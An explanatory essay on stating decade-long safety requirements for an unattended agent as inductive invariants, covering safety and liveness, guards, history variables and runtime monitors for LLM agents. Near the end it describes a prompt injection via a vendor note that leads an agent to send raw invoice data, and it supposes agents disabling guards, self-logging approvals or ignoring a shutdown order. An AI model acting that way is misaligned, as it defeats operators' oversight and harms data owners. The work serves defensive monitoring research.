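# Which decade-scale safety requirements can be stated as inductive invariants

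## What an inductive invariant is, and the example used throughout

An inductive invariant is a condition on the state of a system that holds when the system starts and that no possible step of the system can break. It therefore holds for as long as the system runs. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s to prove programs correct, and control engineers use a close relative of it for machines that act on the physical world. It is useful for anyone who wants to leave an agent (an AI system in charge of some equipment) running for decades with nobody watching. If the description of the system is right, an inductive invariant covers the agent's whole run, whereas a good record over two years is evidence only about those two years. However, many requirements for such an agent do not fit this form as first written, and some cannot fit it at all.

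### States, steps and runs

A *state* is everything the model records about the agent and its surroundings at one moment, such as whether a valve is open, how much fuel is in the tank, and which orders are waiting. A *step* is a move from one state to the next. The agent causes some steps and its surroundings cause others, such as a request arriving or a pipe bursting. What can happen next depends only on the present state, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

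A *run* is an infinite sequence of states, each one step on from the last. Real machines stop, so Leslie Lamport's *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025) lets a stopped program repeat its last state for ever, which is simpler than having separate finite and infinite runs. Lamport also warns against picturing the states as ticks of a clock, because a microsecond may pass between one state and the next, and a day before the one after that.

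The *world model* describes which steps are possible. A proof about the system covers only the runs that the world model permits, so if somebody left out a step, the proof does not cover it. This matters a good deal over a decade. Lamport points out that a concurrent program (one in which several processes run at once) can work correctly for years and then start to fail often, because a small change to the hardware, the operating system or a neighbouring program causes executions that had never occurred before. Testing reaches only a tiny fraction of the possible executions, so he proposes showing that every one of them is correct and stating explicitly what the program assumes about its environment, while assuming no more than necessary.

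### The induction rule

Call the condition Inv. Let Init describe the starting states and Next the possible steps, and let Inv′, with a prime, mean that the condition holds in the state after the step. Inv is an inductive invariant when both of these are true:

1. Init ⇒ Inv. The condition holds in every starting state.
2. Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′. If the condition holds in a state, it also holds in every state that is one possible step further on.

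The first fact establishes that the condition holds in state 0. The second extends this to state 1, then state 2, and so on to every later state. Neither fact depends on how long the system runs, so an operator who extends the run from ten years to thirty doesn't need a new proof, provided the world model still fits. Proving the second fact takes one check for each kind of step in the world model, so a system with five kinds of step needs five checks whether it takes ten steps or ten million.

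The requirement we care about, P, usually does not itself pass these two checks. *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance* (Lamport, 2018) therefore lists a third fact to prove, Inv ⇒ P, which means that P holds wherever the inductive condition, Inv, holds.

The rule took its present shape in work on programs with several processes. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, extended Robert Floyd's method for single-process programs to multiprocess ones. In a note on the paper, he credits the underlying idea of invariance to a 1975 paper by Ed Ashcroft. Lamport's first example is a producer that puts messages into a buffer that holds up to b messages and a consumer that takes them out. He wants to show that the number of messages in the buffer never drops below 0 or rises above b. He attaches a condition to each point in each process and calls a state legitimate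 when the conditions at the processes' current points are all true. He then verifies that the initial state is legitimate and that any step from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state.

With two processes, a step by the producer might break a condition that the consumer relies on, so Lamport also has to check each process's steps against the other's conditions. Similarly, the weather, the machinery and other people can break conditions that an unattended agent relies on, so Next should include their steps as well as the agent's.

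### Why a true invariant may fail the rule

The example is a pump that must never run against a closed valve. The state has three parts: the valve is open or closed, the pump is on or off, and the queue holds a start or is empty. Initially the valve is closed, the pump is off and the queue is empty. Five steps are possible.

| Step | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | always | valve open |
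| Queue a start | the valve is open | a start is in the queue |
| Start the pump | a start is in the queue | pump on, queue unchanged |
| Stop the pump and clear the queue | always | pump off, queue empty |
| Close the valve | the pump is off and the queue is empty | valve closed |

The requirement P is "if the pump is on, the valve is open". It is true in every state the system can reach, which makes it an *invariant*. P also holds in the state where the pump is off, the valve is closed and a start is in the queue, because the pump is off. But the system can start the pump from that state, which leaves the pump on and the valve closed. So P fails the second check.

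This state can never occur, because a start enters the queue only while the valve is open, and the valve cannot close until the queue is empty. But P does not include this fact, and the induction assumes only that the present state satisfies P. It assumes nothing about how the system got there. The definition in Lamport's *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) requires a step from any possible state that satisfies the condition to preserve it, even if no execution can reach that state.

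The fix is to add the missing fact to the condition. Computer scientists call this *strengthening*, which means taking an invariant that is true but not inductive and adding conditions until it is inductive. Here the stronger condition, Q, is "if the pump is on or a start is in the queue, the valve is open". Q holds initially because the pump is off and the queue is empty. The five steps go as follows.

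- Opening the valve leaves the valve open, so Q holds afterwards.
- Queuing a start is possible only with the valve open, and it does not move the valve.
- Starting the pump is possible only with a start in the queue. Q held before the step, so the valve was open, and starting the pump does not move it.
- Stopping the pump and clearing the queue makes the "if" part of Q false, and Q holds.
- Closing the valve is possible only with the pump off and the queue empty. They stay that way, so the "if" part is false again.

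A system that has stopped repeats its last state, so it cannot cause a new violation. Q also implies P, because a running pump is one of the two cases in which Q requires an open valve. Only the check on starting the pump uses the assumption that Q held before the step, and this is the check that P failed.

Of the eight combinations of valve, pump and queue, P holds in six and Q in five, but the system can reach only four. The fifth state in Q has the pump on, the valve open and the queue empty. No run reaches it, because only a stop clears the queue. Q is still inductive, because every step from that state leads to a state in Q. An inductive invariant may contain unreachable states as long as no step from them leads out of it.

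Lamport teaches the same point with a shared counter x that starts at 0. Each of N processes reads x into a private copy, sets x to that copy plus one, and stops. Once all of them have stopped, x is at most N, but this condition is not inductive. It holds when all but one process have stopped and the last is about to write with a private copy equal to N, because it only restricts x once every process has stopped. The last write then sets x to N + 1 and breaks the condition. Lamport's stronger condition is that neither x nor the private copy of any process about to write exceeds the number of processes that have stopped. Each write sets x to at most one more than that number, which goes up by one in the same step, so the condition still holds.

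Every invariant follows from some inductive invariant, as Lamport notes. (The set of reachable states is one, though writing it down may be impractical.) A requirement that fails the second check may therefore still be true. It helps to check whether the system can reach the state where the bad step starts. If it can, the requirement is false and the design has to change. If it can't, some fact about the system rules that state out, and that fact should be added to the requirement.

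Finding the right addition takes practice, and even experienced people can get it wrong. Lamport ran a randomised check on three of his old specifications, each with a condition he had believed to be inductive, and found that none of the conditions was inductive.

### When the agent chooses its actions

The system in the valve example was built so that the valve cannot close while the pump is on. An agent that chooses freely among its actions has no such restrictions until somebody adds them. For almost any condition worth having, some of the agent's choices would break it, so the first question is whether the agent *can* keep the condition.

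A *controlled invariant* is a condition the agent can keep true: from every state that satisfies it, some available action preserves it whatever the surroundings do. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (2025) gives the definition for a system that moves in discrete time. With x for the state, u for the action, w for the disturbance from outside and x′ for the next state, a set S of permitted states qualifies if

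for every x in S there is an available u such that, for every possible w, x′ is in S.

The order of the phrases matters because the agent must choose u before it learns w, so a single u must work for every possible w. Since x′ is also in S, the agent can choose such a u again at the next step and at every step after that.

*Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018), a study of autonomous driving, treats this as a game between controller and disturbance. The controller wins from a state if it can keep the system forever within the states the requirement allows, whatever the disturbance does. The states from which it wins form the largest controlled invariant. This set is often smaller than the allowed set because, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains, a controller generally cannot keep the system within the allowed set from every state in it.

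The world model determines how much smaller the subset is. Suppose the surroundings can shut the valve faster than the agent can stop the pump. Then "if the pump is on, the valve is open" is no longer a controlled invariant, because once the pump is running, the agent can't prevent a violation. Only "the pump is off" remains within the requirement, and the agent can keep it true by never starting the pump. A mechanical interlock that holds the valve open while the pump runs would remove the sudden closure from the world model and make the larger condition a controlled invariant again.

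A *guard* is a check before each action that blocks any action that could break the invariant. When the agent proposes an action, the guard computes every next state the world model allows and permits the action only if the condition holds in all of them. If the run starts inside a controlled invariant, that invariant becomes an inductive invariant of the guarded system, because every step that is still possible preserves the condition. A controlled invariant also ensures that at least one action passes the check from each state inside it, so the guard never rejects every action. If the condition is not a controlled invariant, the system can reach a state where every action fails the check, including doing nothing.

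Engineers have built guards under several names. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward by trial and error, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed constructing a "shield" from a formal specification. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield as a module that modifies or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. Control engineers call a guard a safety filter. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a filter has a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that can always keep the system safe, and a scheme for substituting the fallback when an action fails the check. The guarantee has the same form as the induction rule. If the system starts inside the fallback's controlled invariant and the filter rejects every action that fails the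 monitor, the system stays safe at every later step.

The proof covers the actions the guard allows, whatever the agent's reason for proposing them, and this is its main attraction when nobody fully understands the agent. It applies equally to a learned policy, a mistaken one and a hostile one. The proof depends on assumptions that have to hold for the whole ten years: every action goes through the guard, the guard reads the state correctly, and the world model includes every step that can occur. If the agent can switch off or rewrite the guard, the world model has to include that action and the guard has to block it.

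### The pumping station

The numerical example is an invented pumping station. An agent runs it unattended, drawing water from an aquifer for nearby farms. The agent makes one decision a minute for ten years, so it takes 10 × 365.25 × 1,440 = 5,259,600 steps.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Pumping | up to 120 litres a minute |
| Natural recharge of the aquifer | 50 litres a minute |
| Permitted deficit in the aquifer | 10 million litres |
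| Fuel at the start | 6,000 litres, with no refills |
| Fuel use in ordinary running | up to 0.002 litres a minute |
| Shutdown sequence | 60 minutes, at up to 0.5 litres of fuel a minute |
| Irrigation requests | every day |

At the full rate, each minute of pumping adds 70 litres to the deficit, seven millionths of what the permit allows. No single minute does noticeable damage, but pumping at that rate without a break uses up the whole allowance in about 99 days. Fuel is also tight. At the highest ordinary rate of use, 6,000 litres last 3 million minutes, or about 5.7 years, and a full shutdown can use another 30 litres.

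In plain words, the people responsible for the station want the following.

1. The pump never runs against a closed valve.
2. The aquifer's deficit never exceeds 10 million litres.
3. The station always has enough fuel left to shut down properly.
4. If the operator orders a shutdown, the station eventually completes it and stays off.
5. Until then, the station keeps on serving the irrigation requests.
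6. The chance of a serious failure over the ten years is small, and the farms are no worse off than they would have been without the agent.

Engineers could fairly call all six "safety requirements". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* defines safety as freedom from conditions that could lead to an unacceptable loss, and counts injury, pollution and mission failure among the losses. The technical term *safety property* is narrower. Lamport introduced it for a requirement that something will not happen, and contrasted it with a *liveness property*, a requirement that something must happen. The term describes a requirement's form, not its importance, so "the lamp on the gate never turns blue" is a safety property. The fourth requirement is not a safety property, even though lives might depend on it, because a station that has not yet shut down might still do so later.

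## Deciding whether a finite record could prove a violation

The argument that the shutdown requirement is not a safety property can be turned into a test for any requirement. In this test, the log of the agent's run stops at some moment, and someone has to decide from it whether the agent broke the requirement. For now, we assume that the log lists every state so far, though a real log holds only what the sensors report. The test has four steps.

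1. Write the requirement as a set of acceptable runs.
2. Ask whether every run outside the set goes wrong at a definite point, so that the log up to that point proves the violation whatever happens afterwards. If so, the requirement is a safety property.
3. If not, ask whether every finite log, however bad, could still continue into an acceptable run. If so, the requirement is a liveness property.
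4. If the answer is no both times, split the requirement into a safety property and a liveness property and treat them separately.

Writing down the set of runs is often the hardest part. "Remain useful" can't be classified until someone defines that set by deciding, for example, whether a station that waters one farm once a year counts as useful. "The chance of a serious failure is small" is neither true nor false of any single run, so it is a hyperproperty, a requirement on a set of runs taken together.

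### The two definitions

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave Lamport's terms "safety" and "liveness" the exact definitions that are still standard. Let σ and β be infinite sequences of states and α a finite one. σ[i] is the first i states of σ, and αβ is α followed by β. A requirement P is a set of infinite sequences.

- **Safety:** for every σ, if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that for every β, σ[i]β ∉ P.
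- **Liveness:** for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch that cannot be extended to a run in P. It is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch can be extended to a run in P.

A breach of a safety property must happen at an identifiable moment, but the good thing that a liveness property requires does not have to happen at one. For example, "the station serves requests again and again forever" is a liveness property, and it is not complete at any minute of the run.

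In both definitions, β can be any sequence of states, including one the machinery could never produce. For example, a fuel tank can be empty in one state and full in the next. A requirement's class therefore depends on its wording and on what a state records, not on which steps are possible.

Any number of safety properties together make another safety property, so a long list of prohibitions is still a safety property. Liveness properties, however, can contradict each other. "The station eventually shuts down for good" and "the station goes on serving requests forever" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both. The station's list avoids this conflict by requiring service only until the shutdown.

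### Splitting a requirement that is neither

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses a topology in which safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets. The web note *Defining Safety and Liveness* gives a short proof that doesn't need topology.

Given P, let P̄ be the set of runs whose every finite prefix can be extended to a run in P. Let L be the set of runs that are in P or outside P̄.

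- P̄ is a safety property. If a run is outside P̄, one of its opening stretches has no continuation in P. Every other run with the same opening is outside P̄ for the same reason, so nothing later can repair it.
- L is a liveness property. Take any finite stretch. If it has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside P̄, which also puts them in L.
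- P is the intersection of P̄ and L. A run in P is in L by definition, and it is in P̄ because the run itself continues each of its openings into P. In the other direction, a run in both P̄ and L is not outside P̄, so it can only be in L by being in P.

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) gave a different proof of the theorem in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* and checked it in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

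The requirement "serve requests until the retirement date is announced, then shut down", where "shut down" means shut down and stay down, can be violated in several ways. The station might go out of service before the announcement, or shut down after it and later restart. A log can prove either violation in the minute it happens. The station might also receive the announcement and never shut down. No log can prove that, because the station could still shut down in the next hour, so the requirement is not a safety property. It is not a liveness property either, because nothing the station does later can make up for going out of service early.

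To find P̄, ask which finite logs could still end well. They are the logs in which the station stayed in service until the announcement and has not restarted after shutting down. The two parts are then:

- **Safety part:** the station is in service at every moment before the announcement, and after its retirement shutdown it never restarts.
- **Liveness part:** if the operator announces the date, the station eventually shuts down.

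This liveness part is simpler than the L in the proof, which also admits every run that breaks the safety part. Both have the same intersection with the safety part.

If nobody ever announces a date, the split allows the station to serve forever. Alpern and Schneider's example of a mixed property, "until", is stricter because it requires the closing event to happen. On that reading, the liveness part would also require the operator to announce a date eventually, which the agent cannot make happen.

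The choice of split matters because Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties, provided there are at least two possible states. If the retirement requirement were split that way, no one could prove a violation of either half from a finite log, even though the original requirement forbids closing early. Using P̄ as one half avoids this problem. P̄ is the smallest safety property that contains P, so any violation of P that can be proved from a finite log also violates P̄.

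### Which kind of proof each class needs

Programmers had long proved safety properties with invariants and liveness properties with measures that decrease as the program runs. Alpern and Schneider (1986) showed why in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*. They expressed a requirement as a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a run one state at a time. The automaton rejects the run if it has no move for the next state it reads, or if it eventually stops visiting its accepting states. The first kind of rejection corresponds to a bad thing happening, and the second to a good thing failing to happen.

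To prove that a system meets the requirement, we attach a condition on the system to each state of the automaton. We then use the two checks of the induction rule to show that the condition holds whenever the automaton is in that state.

What remains to be proved depends on the class of property. For a safety property, the automaton can be built so that every loop passes through an accepting state. It then rejects a run only when it has no move, and the attached conditions must rule this out, so the whole proof is an invariance argument.

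For a liveness property, the automaton always has a move, but it may cycle forever through non-accepting states. Ruling this out requires a *ranking function* (Alpern and Schneider call it a variant function), a measure that falls with each step and cannot fall forever. During the station's shutdown sequence, the number of minutes left would work, since it falls from 60 to 0. The attached conditions are still needed, for example to show that nothing resets the count.

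So safety properties are the candidates for inductive invariants. An invariant can help prove a liveness requirement, but it cannot express one. Some safety properties need extra state before they can be stated as invariants. *Defining Safety and Liveness* points out that invariants are the safety properties one can judge from a single state, while judging "if x is 0, then x is 1 three steps later" takes several states. In Alpern and Schneider's method, the automaton's state records the necessary history.

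### What a guard can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studied mechanisms that watch a system's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a mechanism sees only one run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. It cannot see the future, so it cannot allow a bad history on the chance that later steps will make the run acceptable. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that any rule meeting these conditions is a safety property, so no mechanism of this kind can enforce a liveness requirement. In his example, the mechanism can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop acting altogether.

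There are also some safety properties that a guard can't enforce by halting the system. "Nobody waits more than N seconds" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the system halts, so someone could still wait too long. If the rule counts the system's own steps instead of seconds, a guard can enforce it by halting the system, but anyone waiting would still be left waiting.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made this exact by separating the actions a guard can block from those it can only observe. Roughly, a guard can enforce a safety property if every violation is caused by an action it can block, and if a computer can decide which histories are still acceptable. In the paper's examples, a guard can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking logins, but it cannot enforce "a delivery follows each request within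 three time units", because the passage of time causes the violation and the guard cannot block that. Similarly, the station's guard can keep the pump off for three minutes after a fault alarm, but it cannot get water to a farm within a day by blocking actions alone. A guard with a fallback policy can do more, such as starting the shutdown sequence itself before a deadline.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applied the analysis to AI agents that send emails and make payments. A gate that never interferes with a compliant run and always gets correct answers to its factual questions can enforce exactly those safety policies whose acceptable histories its memory can recognise. For example, it can enforce a limit on total transfers per recipient per day by keeping a counter for each recipient and day. It cannot enforce "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it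 cannot recall a payment once sent, and blocking the payment would interfere with runs in which the confirmation would have followed.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that runtime monitors for agents built on large language models (LLMs) offer only one-step or short-horizon guarantees. The short horizon need not be a weakness if the one-step check keeps the system inside a controlled invariant.

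### Sorting nine plain requirements

| Requirement | Log that would prove a violation | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Never run the pump against a closed valve | one state with the pump on and the valve closed | safety |
| Never exceed the lifetime limit on the aquifer's deficit | one state with a deficit above 10 million litres | safety |
| Never open the sluice without prior approval | an opening with no approval before it | safety, but needs memory |
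| Shut down one day | none | liveness |
| Shut down by year ten | 5,259,600 steps without a shutdown | safety |
| Keep average draw below recharge, over the whole endless run | none, because the pump could stay off from now on | liveness |
| Cause only finitely many floods | none | liveness |
| Serve until the announcement, then shut down | an early closure or a restart, but nothing shows a shutdown that never comes | neither, so split it |
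| Remain useful | depends on what counts as useful | not yet a set of runs |

The limit on the deficit is a safety property even though the aquifer can recover. The deficit must never exceed 10 million litres, and a later recovery does not remove the bad minute from the log.

A station that has caused a thousand floods can still satisfy the requirement about floods by causing no more, so the requirement does not limit harm, although it sounds as if it does. Manolios and Trefler (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, give an abstract version from Martin Rem, in which "the number of *a*'s is finite" and "the number of *a*'s is infinite" are both liveness properties. "At most three floods" is a safety property, because a fourth flood proves a violation.

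Adding a time bound often turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Shut down one day" becomes "shut down by year ten", and "serve every request eventually" becomes "serve every request within 24 hours". *ProbGuard* (2025), which monitors LLM agents in driving and household tasks, treats requirements for a response within a bound as "the system never reaches the violation state". The bounded requirement is stricter, so a station that shuts down safely in year eleven violates it despite satisfying the original. The operator should choose the bound for practical reasons, because one chosen only to make the proof easier may rule out good runs.

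Applying the test is safer than relying on a requirement's label. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 properties for systems of cooperating AI agents and groups them under headings that include liveness, safety, completeness and fairness. One of the fairness properties, that every call to another agent eventually receives a response, is a liveness property by Alpern and Schneider's definition.

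Another property on their list, that it is always possible to reach a state in which the main agent replies to the user, does not fit the test. It concerns which futures remain possible, and a log records only the one that happened. Manolios and Trefler proved versions of the splitting theorem for requirements on branching futures. For the pumping station, a more direct approach is to turn "the operator can always still shut the station down" into a condition on states, which is possible once the world model identifies the states from which a shutdown can be completed.

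### Violations that the sensors miss

Safety and liveness are defined over states, but a real log holds readings. Suppose the station's flow meter reads 5 per cent low and the station draws 52 litres every minute. The log shows 49.4 litres, less than the natural recharge of 50, so the recorded deficit stays at zero. The true deficit grows by 2 litres a minute and passes 10 million litres after 5 million minutes, or about nine and a half years. At that point the station violates a safety property, but no log from that meter will show it, and a guard that relies on the meter will not prevent it.

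The test should therefore be repeated on the log as the sensors would record it. If an acceptable run and an unacceptable one could leave the same log, the log cannot prove the violation. One remedy is to allow for the worst error. If the meter can read at most 5 per cent low, the guard should count each recorded litre as 1.053 litres. The 5 per cent limit then becomes an assumption of the world model, and somebody has to keep the meter within it for ten years.

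Missing events cause the same problem as bad readings. Schneider requires the guard's input to be both correct and complete. His rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the guard recognises every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. For AI agents, it also matters who can write to the log. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that policies which use timing or relations between events are more discriminating, but also depend on content that an attacker can write into the log. A rule that requires prior approval provides little protection if the agent can log the approval itself.

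Recognising other events takes judgement, such as deciding whether an email contains personal data. A fallible classifier has to trade missed violations against false alarms. Ray shows that in the simplest case, where blocking does not affect what the agent proposes next, no rule using the same information can do better than the best such trade-off.

### Why no test can refute a liveness requirement

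Amjad and colleagues explain that a requirement checked against a finite log can be true, false or undecided. "The pump never runs against a closed valve" is undecided until a violation makes it false. "The station eventually shuts down" is undecided until a shutdown makes it true, and it can never become false. "Every request eventually gets served" stays undecided forever, because another request could always arrive and go unanswered.

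Suppose the operator orders a shutdown on the first day and the agent ignores the order for ten years. After more than five million steps, "eventually shuts down" is still undecided, just as it was after the first minute. The operator therefore learns nothing from a test that finds no violations of a liveness requirement, since an agent that will never shut down would get the same result. Testers usually add a time limit, which makes the test informative, but they are then testing the safety property "shuts down within N minutes".

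A log can show that a requirement will never be met if the world model rules out every continuation that would meet it. For example, if the fuel tank is empty, no refill is possible and the shutdown sequence burns fuel, the station will never complete a shutdown. The log then proves a violation of a different requirement on the station's list, that it always has enough fuel left to shut down properly, which is a safety property.

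## Adding the memory that makes a requirement inductive

"Never open the sluice without prior approval" is a safety property, but no condition on the sluice alone can express it. Suppose that in one run the agent opens the sluice after the operator approves, and in another it opens the sluice without asking. Both runs end with the sluice open, so any condition on the sluice is either true at the end of both or false at the end of both, even though only the second run violates the requirement.

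A model's state includes everything from the past that affects what can happen next. The state may omit an approval, because the sluice motor works whether or not anyone approved.

The remedy is to add a variable, h, that records the approval. It starts as false, becomes true when the operator approves, and never changes again. The requirement is now "if the sluice is open, h is true", which anyone can judge from a single state. Computer scientists call h a *history variable*, a kind of *auxiliary variable*, which is added to the model to remember what a requirement needs without changing what the system can do. Lamport and Merz (2017) mention this use in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, a guide to Lamport's language for describing systems. A rule that one kind of action must come before another becomes an invariant once a history variable records when actions occurred.

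Recording an approval does not stop the agent from opening the sluice without one, so the new condition still has to pass the two checks of the induction rule. Suppose a padlock holds the sluice shut and the operator approves the opening by removing it. On its own, the condition fails the second check, because it allows a state with the padlock off and h false, from which the agent can open the sluice. Adding "if the padlock is off, h is true" makes it inductive. Nobody has to build h in this design, because only the proof uses it.

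Without a padlock, a guard has to block the opening while h is false, so the station needs a real memory of the approval. Learn TLA+'s *Auxiliary Variables* advises engineers to mark clearly which variables belong to the machine. A design shouldn't depend on a variable nobody can implement.

### When an extra variable changes nothing

A proof about the enlarged model is only useful if it also applies to the original system. Lamport and Merz give conditions that guarantee this, and anyone can check them by reading the definitions:

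1. A formula in the other variables gives the starting value of h.
2. For each kind of step, a formula gives the next value of h. It may use the old value of h, and the other variables before and after the step.
3. Nothing else changes. In particular, h never affects whether a step is possible.

Under these conditions, computing h from the formulas, state by state, turns any run of the original system into a run of the enlarged one. Deleting h from a run of the enlarged system gives a run of the original. A requirement on the original variables therefore holds in both systems or in neither.

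The value of h does not change when the system repeats its last state, so h cannot measure how long the system has been stopped. The world model needs a clock with its own steps to measure that. Apart from this limit, h can hold almost anything, including a saved copy of an earlier state (useful for liveness) or a simulation of the aquifer without the agent.

Some proofs also need a guess about the future. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, studied how to prove that a detailed description of a system implements a more abstract one. The usual method is to calculate the abstract state from the detailed state at every moment. This can fail if a choice happens earlier in the abstract description than it needs to. For example, a plan for the station might have the agent choose a farm each morning, while the real agent chooses at noon and does nothing visible before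 then. The two descriptions allow the same visible behaviour, but in the morning the real state does not yet contain the choice.

A *prophecy variable* supplies the missing choice by predicting it. The prediction can take any possible value, and the model then allows only the choice that matches. This excludes no real run, because each one has a version in which the prediction was right. Abadi and Lamport proved that history and prophecy variables together always suffice under three technical conditions, which suitably written safety specifications can meet. Their original prophecy variables were hard to use, and *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) replaced them with the simpler kind described here. A guard can't use a prophecy variable because it has no information about the future, but a requirement about the past needs only a history variable.

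### Recording the whole past

Any safety property can become a condition on the present state if h lists every state so far. Call the list *still good* if some continuation of it satisfies the requirement P. By the definition of a safety property, a run satisfies P exactly when each of its opening stretches is still good. So the system satisfies P exactly when "h is still good" is an invariant. (For a liveness property, every list is still good, so the condition rules out nothing.)

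Like every invariant, this one follows from an inductive invariant, in this case "h is the start of a possible run of the system and ends in the present state". But that condition implies "h is still good" only if the system satisfies P, so it doesn't help prove that a particular system is safe.

The pumping station could store its whole past, since ten years of states at 100 bytes each take about 526 megabytes. But the list keeps growing and eventually fills any fixed amount of storage, so the guarantee depends on how long the station runs. A memory whose size stays fixed is better.

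### How little memory is enough

John Myhill and Anil Nerode answered this question in the late 1950s for machines that read finite strings, and their idea carries over to runs. Two pasts may share a memory value only if they permit the same futures. With α₁ and α₂ for the two pasts, this means that for every continuation β,

α₁β ∈ P if and only if α₂β ∈ P.

To see why, suppose that α₁ and α₂ have the same memory value, but some β is acceptable after α₁ and not after α₂. A guard that uses only the memory value and the steps of β must either accept β in both cases or reject it in both, so it is wrong in one of them.

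Conversely, the guard can store the same value for all pasts that permit the same futures. If two such pasts continue with the same next state, the longer pasts also permit the same futures, so the guard can compute the new value from the old one and the next state. It therefore needs one value for each group of pasts, and n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ values. The memory only has to separate pasts that end in the same state, because the state separates the rest. A guard that prevents violations also needs no value for pasts that already contain a violation.

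The two papers by Lamport and Merz contain small examples of such savings. In one, a server receives integers and reports whether the latest is the largest so far, the smallest, both or neither. Its reports are the same whether it stores every integer or only the smallest and the largest. In the other, a system that reports the average of its inputs can store the whole sequence, or only the sum and the count.

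A smaller memory also shortens the proof, because Alpern and Schneider's method needs one condition for each automaton state. The sluice rule needs two states, one before the approval and one after.

The table gives sizes for some rules that the station might have.

| Rule | What to remember | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before any opening of the sluice | whether approval has come | 1 bit |
| At most three floods | floods so far, from 0 to 3 | 2 bits |
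| At most one pump start in any 24 hours | minutes until the next permitted start, from 0 to 1,439 | 11 bits |
| A running total of at most 10 million litres | the total in whole litres | 24 bits |
| At most 80,000 litres in any 24 hours | litres drawn in each of the last 1,439 minutes | 10,073 bits are enough |
| Nothing derived from restricted data leaves | which restricted sources each file came from | 1 bit per file for each source |

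No two values of the running total can be merged. For example, after 4,000,000 litres the station may draw another 6,000,000, but after 4,000,001 it may not. The 10,000,001 possible totals need 24 bits, since 23 bits distinguish only 8,388,608 values.

A limit over every 24-hour window needs far more memory, because the guard must track when each litre will drop out of the window. Suppose one station drew its 80,000 litres yesterday morning and another drew the same amount last night. This morning both have the same total for the past day, but the first can soon start pumping again, while the second has to wait until tonight. Storing one minute's draw, which is between 0 and 120 whole litres, takes 7 bits, so storing 1,439 minutes takes 10,073 bits, or about 1.3 kilobytes.

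A guard can use less memory if the operator accepts losing some good runs. It can merge pasts that permit different futures, as long as it then allows only the futures that all of them permit. For example, it could keep one total that restarts at midnight and limit it to 40,000 litres. Any 24 hours overlap at most two calendar days, so the station could draw at most 80,000 litres in that time. A daily limit of 80,000 litres would be unsafe, because the station could draw that much just before midnight and again just after. The total takes 16 bits with the lower limit, but the guard rules out good runs that draw more than 40,000 litres in a calendar day.

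### Tracking where data came from

The last rule in the table needs memory of no fixed size, because the agent can keep creating files. It also shows a weakness of guards that check each action separately. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) points out that such guards miss violations that build up over a series of permitted actions, even without an attacker.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for these cases in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and the request is forbidden only because of where the file's contents came from.

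The monitor therefore records the ancestry of every file. If the agent writes a file z′ after reading z₁ to zₖ, the ancestry L of the new file must include everything in the ancestries of the others:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

This supports the inductive invariant that if a file contains anything derived from restricted data, its recorded ancestry includes that data. Each write preserves the invariant if the monitor sees every input. The rule is deliberately cautious, since it keeps an input's ancestry even when the agent copied nothing from that input. By itself, it would also forbid the permitted totals, because they come from the raw rows too, so the monitor must also consider how the agent derived the file.

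The researchers removed each part in turn to measure how much it contributed. They tested detection at 120 scripted points where an agent was about to break the user's policy. At 80 of these, the violation could be recognised only from earlier events. They also ran an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, 120 times on malicious tasks. In these runs, the monitor blocked any action it flagged or could not classify.

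| Monitor | Cumulative violations caught, of 80 | False alerts, of 120 harmless cases | Unsafe effects carried out, of 120 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 5 | 6 |
| Without ancestry links | 48 | 6 | 18 |
| Without cumulative state | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| Without the user's policy | 30 | 15 | 27 |

The agent carried out unsafe effects in 52 of the 120 runs when nothing was blocked. Detection fell from 86 to 20 per cent when the cumulative state was removed, the largest drop of the three. The complete monitor also blocked some legitimate work, and the agent finished 100 of 120 harmless runs instead of 104.

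The test was fairly small, since its 80 cumulative cases are five variants each of 16 attack templates, not 80 independent attacks. The researchers assumed that the monitor receives complete and trustworthy records. When they withheld part of the records, it caught 51 of the 80. Even with complete records, it missed or could not judge 11, so its record does not meet the invariant's condition of covering every input.

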